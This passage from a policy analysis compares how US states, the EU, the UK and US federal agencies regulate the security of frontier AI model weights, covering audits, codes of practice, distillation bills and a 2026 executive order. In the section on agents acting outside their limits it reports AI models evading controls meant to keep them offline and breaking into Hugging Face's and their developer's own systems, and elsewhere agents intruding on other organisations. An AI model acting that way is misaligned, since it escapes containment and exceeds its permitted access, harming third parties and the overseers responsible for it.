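Illinois adopted California's clause on weights and added outside audits, which California and New York lack. The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, called the audits a significant step beyond those two states' laws. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, had complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", as quoted in AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*.

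Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The duty to publish a framework starts on the same date, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the company has published and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

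The audits cover security controls because the auditor must check compliance with the whole section on frameworks, which requires the company to follow its own practices for protecting weights. If the company's framework requires two-person approval for transfers, the auditor can check the records for transfers that only one person approved. But a company does not violate the law by lacking two-person approval if its framework never mentions it. The auditor may recommend ways to comply better but has no legal security standard to apply, so SB 315 remains at step 3.

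The choice of auditor will matter, because a specialist in testing what models can do might be poorly prepared to find a weakness in a data centre. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he saw nothing in an early version of the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported that later amendments clarified who could do it. The final law requires access to experts in "the safety of frontier models" and forbids financial ties between the auditor and the company, apart from the fee. It does not specifically require cybersecurity expertise or any attempt to steal the weights.

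AIN, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected that its members would have to spend scarce money on lawyers, according to CNHI's *Illinois Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. This is a weak objection to the audits, because they apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The coalition also complained that Illinois had departed from the idea of three states using one framework. This concern is more serious, though a company that already meets California's rules would not need a different security programme for Illinois.

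| Measure | Duty concerning weights | Outside check on the developer | Deadline for incident reports | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Protect models reasonably, including against state hackers | Yearly audit against the legal duty | 72 hours | 6, if it had become law |
| SB 53 | Publish its practices and follow them | None required | 15 days | 3 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish its practices | None required | 72 hours | 3 |
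| SB 315 | Publish its practices and follow them | Yearly audit against the developer's own framework | 72 hours | 3 |

Illinois copied California's rule that stolen weights count only if someone dies or is injured, so its deadline helps less with theft than the table suggests. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### The threat of federal pre-emption

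Congress could pre-empt (override) all three laws. Pozza, Scott and White wrote that the RAISE Act was in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law instead of varying state laws. OpenAI and Google had also asked for pre-emption in 2025.

The effect on security would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, developers would still have a duty to publish, but Illinois would lose its audits, possibly before the first one, which is not required until 2028. A federal law that set a minimum standard for protecting weights would be a better replacement.

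The risk that a weak federal law will replace state laws has probably fallen since the November 2026 elections. The Democrats' rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would override only less stringent state laws, according to Lau and colleagues, though Congress and the courts might disagree about which laws those are. The act's reporting rule for weights is clearly stricter than California's, but its audits are harder to compare with those in Illinois. Democrats also won full control of six more states, so developers may soon face more state laws and have more reason to lobby Congress for a single national one.

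California and Illinois have partly prepared for a federal law. California can let a company follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its law only if they also require comparable independent audits.

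## Responses in the United Kingdom, the European Union and other allies

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers who sell the most advanced AI models in Europe to secure them adequately. No American law in force requires this. California, New York and Illinois only make developers publish how they protect their models' weights. The UK government took up model security earlier than the EU but has relied on guidance and promises.

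### British guidance and the Seoul commitments

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted the AI Safety Summit. The government had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies for the summit, and the document lists practices to help readers judge those policies. One of its nine processes covers security controls, including protection for model weights.

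The advice on staff was more detailed than the promises developers had made at the White House that July. Under it, a company's board would take responsibility for security, and the company would screen everyone with access to its assets, including contractors and temporary workers, according to the risks of each job. It would keep watching for problems after hiring them. Its suppliers would have to meet the same security standards as the company.

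The government also suggested that developers assess a model's risks before training it, because a thief could steal a dangerous model even if the company never meant to release it. William Saunders made a similar argument to American senators a year later. The government also suggested that developers describe their cyber defences directly to security agencies, to keep the details from thieves. Officials called the document a menu and wrote that nobody should read it as "government policy that must be enacted", so it belongs at step 2 of the scale of commitment.

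In May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. They repeated the American promise to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Four more companies joined later. METR's count of companies with published policies included Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

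The Seoul commitments therefore extended the promise about weights to companies outside the United States but did not make it stricter. Signatories may change their approach as long as they explain why, and nobody can penalise a company that neglects its security. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

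### The AI cyber security code and the AI Security Institute

The British government consulted on AI security from May to August 2024 and published the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code is voluntary but worded like a binding rule. For example, developers "shall" give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to work, and "shall" carry out due diligence on outside suppliers.

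This advice could help a frontier developer, but it sets a baseline for UK government purposes across all AI technologies and sectors. The accompanying *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (Sotiropoulos) explains the code through example scenarios. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) noted that one of these is an organisation that uses another company's language model through an online interface. Such an organisation never holds the model's weights, so what it needs to protect differs from what the model's developer needs to protect.

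The code may have more influence as a standard. The government wanted the European standards body ETSI to base a technical specification, TS 104 223, on it. A standard can be written into contracts and regulations that the British government does not control. However, a baseline meant for every AI company is unlikely to stop a well-funded spy agency.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, works directly with developers. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had voluntarily worked with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to evaluate and strengthen the safeguards in their systems. Such safeguards mainly prevent misuse by customers rather than theft of the model. The work depends on deep access that developers provide voluntarily,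 so AISI cannot insist on examining a company's servers. AISI would need security at least as good as the developer's for any work that exposed the model's weights.

Britain has not moved towards a legal duty. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

### The cybersecurity duty in Article 55

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the models and their physical infrastructure.

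The word "adequate" in the AI Act is as vague as "reasonable" was in California's vetoed SB 1047, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, had independent experts draw up a code of practice, which it released on 10 July 2025. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can sign the code and use it to show that they obey the law, or comply in some other way. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

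### What the code requires of developers

The code's safety and security chapter, available in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to withstand. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given its models' current and likely future capabilities. A developer with a model that could automate AI research would find it hard to leave out foreign intelligence agencies.

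The code's minimum list of attackers closely resembles the one for RAND's SL3, but the commitment does not name a RAND level. It specifies the types of attacker but not how much money or skill they have. A company could plan for a lone hacker with $10,000, which is closer to SL2, and still say it had considered attackers other than states.

Having chosen its goal, the company has to put suitable protections in place. The code's appendix lists specific measures, including:

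- managing who can log in, with multifactor authentication
- encrypting the weights
- limiting unmonitored access to the weights by staff
- protecting against insiders
- having independent outsiders review the company's security

A company can replace some of the listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective, and it can introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. This flexibility makes sense because companies' systems differ, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, then has the hard job of deciding whether each alternative is good enough.

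The AI Office gets much of the information it needs for this from a report that signatories submit by the time they put a model on the market. The report describes the company's Security Goal and all its protections, explains how the protections meet the goal, and justifies any alternatives. The company must also state how far the protections match international standards or other guidance, for which the code gives RAND's 2024 report on model weights as an example. A developer could also cite ETSI's specification. Signatories pass on available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows.

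These reports are more useful to a regulator than the frameworks that California requires. The AI Office receives them unredacted, except where a national security law forbids the company to share information. California's attorney general has no right to see what a company removed. A developer generally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

The duty to protect a model applies throughout its life, including before release, but the report is due only when the company brings the model to market. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office might learn that a powerful internal model exists without learning much about how the company guards it.

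The code also exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download, much as the American diffusion rule would have done. The comparison could be difficult if the closed model is worse overall but better at a particular task, such as hacking. As open models improve, the exemption will cover more of the older models that companies still sell.

### How the drafts changed

The experts revised the code several times. At first, a single measure covered both safety and security. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) split them and gave security its own commitment. Companies would also have to protect a version of a model more strongly if they made it more dangerous than usual, for instance to see what it could do without safeguards. The drafters wanted more outside testers to get deep access to models, but only after the benefits had been weighed against the security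 risk.

The second draft also contained numerical targets, known as key performance indicators. One was that the engineering hours spent drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities should reach 75% of the hours spent on the same work for the company's largest non-safety project. Industry lobbyists argued that percentages like this would lock in current methods. They also called the expectations for protecting stored weights overly prescriptive, and wanted requirements based on risks and outcomes instead.

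The drafters removed all the indicators from *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and sharpened the reporting duties. The final text on security lets companies choose their own goal and allows alternatives, which also resembles what industry had requested. The resemblance does not prove that lobbying caused the changes, because the drafters had their own reasons to prefer a code that would not quickly become outdated.

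Some people who commented on the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice wanted more detail because they thought it did not explain clearly enough which safety measures companies needed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's measures with what leading developers already did or had promised to do. This helped the drafters because a company has a weak case for calling a measure unworkable if its competitors already use it.

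### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office discussed compliance with developers and received information from them. The Commission still prefers such discussions to formal action and said they would continue after its powers took effect.

Those powers are considerable. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to:

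maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

For any company with more than €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, during the weekend when the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests in public. Mätzler is probably the better-informed source because he represents AI companies that deal with the office.

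The Commission sent one set of questions, about security, to selected developers of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission wanted evidence of how the companies protected their models and buildings, and how they would prevent theft by people or by other AI systems. It also asked what access outside testers got and how the companies monitored their models after release. The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies, so that figure is not a count of the developers asked about security.

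The Commission did not at first reveal who had received its security questions. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen said in October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. The Commission did not send the questions to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

Ro Khanna asked American companies similar questions in September, but they could ignore him. The Commission can fine a company that fails to answer or gives misleading information, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that by early November all the companies had replied to the Commission and the AI Office was studying their answers. The Commission has not published the answers or any finding on whether a developer's protection is adequate.

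On 6 November, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Companies had reported incidents to the Commission, as the law requires, but Virkkunen said she still did not have complete information. She had learned of some cases from the press, and thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

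Her experience suggests a wider problem with incident reporting. If developers overlook break-ins by their own agents, even though the break-ins leave traces in other people's systems, they could also overlook a careful thief who copies a file.

### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

The AI Office had about 140 staff in spring 2026, including 40 who worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Commission was adding 38 more people to monitor AI companies. The office's staff have many subjects to cover besides lab security. The office has also set up a whistleblower channel, which an engineer could use to report that a company's practices did not match its written answers.

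Its legal powers are also better suited to testing models than to checking security. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model through an online interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. These steps might reveal that a model is good at hacking, but would not show how many employees can copy its weights. According to Mondaq, the office can also inspect premises and interview people, but only for AI systems under its exclusive supervision. These include products that a company builds on its own model, so an inspection of a chatbot might lead officials to the developer's servers. Nobody has publicly tested how far this power extends.

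In November, three groups concerned with AI safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with support from the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. They wanted the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to develop the ability to verify what developers tell it, such as their computing use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own statements (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same argument applies to security, and a practical first step would be to ask each developer for its latest outside security review.

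### Canada, Australia, Japan and joint statements

Allied agencies often address their AI security advice to organisations that use AI. For example, the April 2026 advice from the NSA and Australia's cybersecurity agency did not set expectations for how developers guard their model weights.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the three groups asked EU leaders to support. The board could eventually agree on security levels for developers in several countries, which would reduce the disadvantage a country faces when it alone has strict rules. It is still a proposal, and its supporters have presented it mainly as a response to dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

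### Commitments compared

The table grades the measures by what they require for developers' own security.

| Measure | What developers do about security | Who checks | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK emerging processes, 2023 | Choose from a list of practices | Nobody | 2 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Promise to invest in protecting unreleased weights | Nobody | 2 |
| UK AI cyber security code, 2025 | Follow baseline principles if they wish | Nobody | 2 |
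| AISI's work with developers | Let AISI test safeguards if they wish | AISI, within limits the developer accepts | 2 |
| Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | The AI Office, at its discretion | 5 |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Set a goal, adopt protections and report on them | The AI Office reads the reports, outsiders review security | 2 to sign, but a route to meeting Article 55 |

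By this measure, the EU has been much more receptive than Britain. Article 55 does not reach step 6 because it does not require an outsider to verify every developer's security, although the AI Office can ask questions at any time. If the office decided that "adequate" meant at least SL3 and had independent testers check for it regularly, the EU would have most of what American advocates have asked Congress for.

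### Leverage without many developers

A government that hosts frontier developers can question their staff, inspect their data centres and stop work it considers dangerous. It can also offer intelligence and security vetting in exchange for better protection. European governments have fewer of these options because most frontier developers keep their headquarters and their most important computers in the United States, although Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in France.

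The EU's control over access to European customers partly makes up for this. The AI Act applies to companies from any country that offer their models in Europe, so the Commission could question Chinese developers as well as American ones. However, the code's security commitment stops applying once a developer publishes a model's weights, so it places less of a burden on companies that release open models, as many Chinese developers do.

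Security rules also spread more easily than some other rules. A company can offer a different privacy setting to European users, but protecting a model from theft only in Europe makes little sense, because a thief needs just one copy. If a developer encrypts its weights in an American data centre to satisfy the AI Office, people outside Europe benefit too. CSET expected the code to influence what other governments require of frontier developers.

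The threat of exclusion from the EU market has limits. A company might launch a model late in Europe, or not at all, if compliance cost more than its European sales were worth. It could also use its most powerful model only internally. If the Commission withdrew a badly protected model, European businesses would lose access to it while the weights remained on the same vulnerable servers. Officials would probably get better results from fines and orders to fix specific weaknesses.

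European governments also want access to the models they regulate. In July 2026, the Commission presented a plan for AI and cybersecurity made up mostly of recommendations, while relying on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's (Bertuzzi 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*). Officials may hesitate to fine a company whose help they need to find weaknesses in European software.

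The American government can override these measures. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission had to assess the effect on European users, and could only urge Washington not to discriminate against its partners. American secrecy could also weaken the reports that developers send to Brussels, because a company that gets the NSA's help to protect its weights may have to leave out some details.

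Virkkunen concluded from the June dispute that Europe needed to depend less on foreign technology. That would take years, and the Commission is meanwhile seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with Congress after the American elections in November, but expected it to take time.

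## When government acts on a related threat instead

In 2026, American officials took up three threats related to the theft of model weights: distillation, models that can hack, and AI agents that act outside their limits. Groups that had called for better lab security welcomed some of the resulting measures. None of the measures in force requires developers to protect their weights, although a few would hinder a thief.

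### Distillation

The White House acted on distillation first. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios signed a memorandum promising to share information about attackers with companies, work out good defences and explore ways to punish those responsible. In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), IAPS criticised the memorandum because it did not name the powers agencies would use or address the American chips that help distillers work at scale. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry China's labs.

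The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with the advisory that accused six Chinese companies. They described extraction as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, which is a weaker claim than saying that it gave the orders. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), they recommended that American developers:

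- watch for unusual accounts, such as ones with far more use than their subscriptions would suggest
- subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training
- share information with other developers, cloud companies and firms that resell access

Sharing is useful because distillers can spread their requests thinly. Suppose a company wants 10 billion tokens and collects them through 10,000 accounts over 100 days. The daily amount for each account is:

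10 billion / (10,000 × 100) = 10,000 tokens

That is about 7,500 words, an amount an honest customer might also use, so a developer would have to notice what the accounts have in common. If the accounts are spread across several developers, no single developer can see the whole pattern.

None of this advice would help a developer notice someone copying weights from its servers, because that thief does not need a customer account.

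The House bill targets the distillers themselves. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later. The amended bill would have the Commerce Department identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish a list of them. Officials would vote on adding these companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and the president could freeze their American assets.

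The bill's definition of an attack covers people who query a model in breach of the owner's terms or access controls. The bill would probably not apply to a spy who copied weights from a server, despite its title and its opening section's mention of the loss of weights. It would give developers published advice on stopping extraction and a confidential, voluntary channel for reporting it, but would not require them to improve their security.

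Even distillers might escape the blacklist for past attacks. In the version Huizenga introduced, the vote covers only attacks after the government's first assessment, so the conduct described in the September advisory would not trigger it. The president could still impose sanctions for earlier attacks.

In June, Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to a larger one (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

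Congress has a reasonable legal argument for writing a new law on distillation first. LawAI considers it very unlikely that developers could win a trade-secret case over distillation under current law, whereas stealing files is already a crime. Linwei Ding was convicted of it, and the State Department has sanctioned his company. IAPS wants Congress to declare that extraction counts as significant theft of trade secrets, which would make similar sanctions against distillers possible. But Ding copied thousands of pages even though stealing them was a crime, so legal penalties do not remove the need for protection.

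A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would focus more on defence. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it on 22 October. One of them said in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Under the bill, NIST would work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. According to MeriTalk, NIST would have to begin talking to companies within 180 days and publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but would have no deadline for establishing them.

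Whitesides said that every month China was kept from stealing American progress was another month to build safeguards. Safety advocates give the same reason for protecting weights, and it applies at least as strongly to weight theft, since a distilled model only imitates the original. On distillation, the advisory and the AI Cyber Defense Act are both at step 2 of the scale of commitment, but neither sets a standard for securing weights.

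Better defences against distillation could make model weights a more attractive target for theft. IAPS made a similar argument in 2025 about export controls on chips. A state whose companies can no longer copy American models cheaply through customer accounts might put more effort into stealing the weights. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason to strengthen weight security and defences against distillation together.

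### The request for weight security after Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at hacking to release to the public. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. If someone stole the model, Anthropic would lose control over who used it.

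IAPS made this connection in May. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, gave the White House ten requests, and the first was to protect weights and other strategic AI assets from theft and sabotage. They wrote that most frontier companies were vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals, and recommended three actions:

- The White House should speed up work on standards for high-security data centres, with research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware.
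- Agencies and companies should run a small, highly secure facility for using models, to find out whether such protection is feasible and what it costs.
- The NSA should extend its existing industry partnerships to developers and data centres that hold weights, and help them detect threats.

These modest requests would give developers tools and warnings without requiring any company to use them, much like a smaller version of Sella Nevo's sprint to SL5.

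### How the White House shelved its order and then signed it

The White House was already preparing an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, and Politico published a draft on 22 May (Pompilio 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The White House invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing, then abruptly cancelled it. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett 2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had campaigned against the draft overnight, and Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

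Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR describes two notable changes from the draft. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The White House also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

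Neither change concerned protecting weights, so there is no sign that the industry campaign removed a requirement to do so. Nor did the campaign win the ban on licensing, because the May draft already contained one. The episode still shows how much resistance a voluntary measure could meet, and an order requiring companies to spend money on security would probably have met more.

### What the June order does about weights

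The order tells the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development, give the government up to 30 days of early access, and work with officials to choose which other partners get it next. Because the framework sets no minimum, a developer could offer a week of access or none.

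The White House text does not contain the word "weights", and no provision requires developers to protect them. The precautions in the section on early access apply to the government's use of a model, not to the developer's servers. The order also does not specify whether officials would receive a copy of the weights or only send questions to a model on the developer's computers. Mondaq (2026) advised developers to consider, before taking part, whether their weights would be adequately protected.

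One more section could apply to a theft, because it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This would cover a hacker who used an AI agent to get into a developer's network and then copied the developer's weights, but not someone like Ding, who used his work laptop and a notes app. The section creates no new crimes, and a prosecution would usually come too late to get the weights back.

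The NSA's decisions could have been a good basis for a security requirement, because a state that wanted to attack American networks would especially want to steal the models that do best on the benchmark. The White House could have asked developers to meet SL3 or SL4 for those models, even if only as a voluntary goal. Under the policy as written, a model can receive the designation even if hundreds of employees can copy it.

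IAPS got a better response to some of its other requests, as the table shows.

| Request in *After Mythos* | What the June order contains |
|---|---|
| Standards for high-security data centres | Nothing |
| A secure pilot for running models | Nothing |
| NSA help for developers in detecting threats to weights | Nothing, though the NSA would deal with developers over testing |
| Faster sharing of information about software flaws | A clearinghouse led by the Treasury |
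| Wider use of AI to defend networks | More federal services and tools for this purpose |
| Government tests of models that companies use only internally | Tests of models under development, if the developer asks |
| More AI experts in government | Wider hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
| Accreditation for outside auditors of developers | Nothing |

The request on model weights made more progress outside the order. NSPM-11, signed three days later, offered NSA partnerships to willing companies, and NIST published its draft analysis of data centre security in July. The government therefore addressed the subject, but it made the help optional and left it out of the order, which attracted most of the attention.

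Advocates mostly welcomed the order. Rocco reported in *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances* that Americans for Responsible Innovation applauded it. In 2025, the group had asked for intelligence agencies to test developers' defences. Rosen and O’Brien wrote in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that the order advanced several of the memo's recommendations. They and their colleagues then asked for longer access, outside evaluators and tests for dangers beyond hacking, but did not repeat the request to secure weights.

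O'Brien wanted the NSA to examine even models that companies never plan to release. This could indirectly help prevent theft. Companies often use their most capable models internally first, and officials cannot judge how much protection a model needs without knowing what it can do.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute feared that officials would use it to gain control over many other aspects of AI. According to Mondaq, companies might find the voluntary framework hard to refuse, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation. If so, officials could get answers about weight security just by asking during the tests.

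### Mandatory reviews in the American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer wants such tests to be compulsory. In 2025 he cosponsored the House bill for an NSA playbook on theft, which Congress weakened into Section 6601. On 10 November 2026, he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which focuses on what models can do once people use them.

According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to certain models before first releasing them and again after major changes, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the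 government missed its deadline.

The bill is much stricter than the June order. Its effect on lab security would depend on what the NSA could recommend. If the agency could tell a developer to restrict access to the weights before release, the review would work somewhat like a licence with a security condition. MeriTalk mentions only reviews of dangerous abilities, which a company with a harmless model and weak security could pass.

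The review may also come too late to prevent theft. A developer may keep a finished model on its servers for months before releasing it, and a spy could copy the weights before the review began. By William Saunders's argument to senators, strong protection should have been in place well before then.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees with less than two months left in the current Congress. Gottheimer has said he wants the next Congress to take up rogue AI agents and national security, among other subjects.

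### Agents that act outside their limits

The measures on AI agents followed real incidents. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a statement that Hansen links to, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research systems. An agent that can do this might also be able to reach OpenAI's model weights.

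In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents, in line with a recommendation in the AI Action Plan. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices cover five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Under the practices, a developer should watch for unexpected activity, shut down an agent that misbehaves, confirm that the problem is contained before letting agents resume work, and notify the government.

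Of these measures, the October practices would do the most to hinder a thief, mainly by limiting access and network connections. A company that practises shutting down suspicious processes quickly could also interrupt a large transfer of weights. But a shutdown will not stop an employee who carries a disk out of the building or sells a password to a foreign agency.

The White House also turned to self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. An auditor could examine how a company protects its weights, but a company that did badly in the audit would face no legal penalty. Like the October practices, the accord is at step 2 of the scale.

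### Foundations for lab security, or a distraction from it

Supporters can argue that these measures build agencies and contacts that lab security will need. Brianna Rosen thought the June order began to establish "institutional foundations" for handling more capable models. Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote in its *Rapid Reaction* (2026) that companies that took part in federal reviews would build working relationships with the government. She also thought a lab would accept scrutiny more readily if its competitors did the same, which is one way to reduce the disadvantage of being the only careful company.

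Practical reasons support this view. Officials who test a frontier model have to learn which engineers run it, where the company keeps it and how to handle it safely. A channel for reporting distillation could later carry reports of stolen weights. Investigators who trace networks of false accounts may learn to recognise the same intelligence services elsewhere.

But officials can build contacts among the wrong people. Nicholas Leiserson, another IST commentator, found it deeply concerning that the Treasury would lead the clearinghouse, since neither AI nor cybersecurity is among its main skills. A developer would also not ask specialists in customer fraud how to shield a building against radio eavesdropping. The contacts will help lab security only if they include the agencies and company staff responsible for it.

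The less favourable view is that the measures use up time and political support while the weights stay exposed. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* warned that no major AI company had sufficient security and that the country was not ready for foreign theft and sabotage of its AI. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center helped write the October practices but has apparently not published the guidance on theft that Section 6601 requires. This is some evidence for the less favourable view, but it is not conclusive, because guidance on theft may be harder to write.

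People with other priorities make the opposite complaint. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argued that a focus on keeping advanced models away from bad actors may divert money and attention from repairing weak cyber infrastructure. Officials have limited time, but each group tends to think its own subject is being neglected. Showing that lab security lost out in this case would require evidence that agencies moved staff away from it, or that legislators dropped a bill on theft because they had already passed or introduced one on something else.

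A simpler danger, visible in the arguments for these bills, is that people conflate the threats. Hansen opens with the models that escaped during tests and recommends the distillation bill as a first response, arguing that it would buy time to develop AI safely. Huizenga cited Mythos's hacking abilities as a reason to stop China from stealing American technology, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A legislator who votes for a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act could easily believe that Congress has dealt with the theft of model weights.

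Officials could reduce this danger without waiting for a new law. When a developer brings a model to the NSA for testing, the agency could ask how many people can copy the model's weights and offer to test the defences around them. NSPM-11 already allows the agency to offer such help. Companies that share information about distillation could also share reports of attempted weight theft, and Congress could extend the House bill's definition of an attack to cover both.

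## Telling advocacy's influence from other causes

Safety groups asked governments to protect AI models, and governments then wrote policies on the subject, but this does not show that the groups caused the policies. Officials were also worried about China, developers wanted to protect their property, and events such as DeepSeek's rise gave everyone new reasons to act. Three tests help to separate the causes:

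- whether the policy contains distinctive wording or ideas that advocates had already published
- whether officials, sponsors or drafters credit the source
- whether other causes would probably not have produced the policy alone

The wording has to be distinctive because many people would write "improve cybersecurity" without help. In terms of odds:

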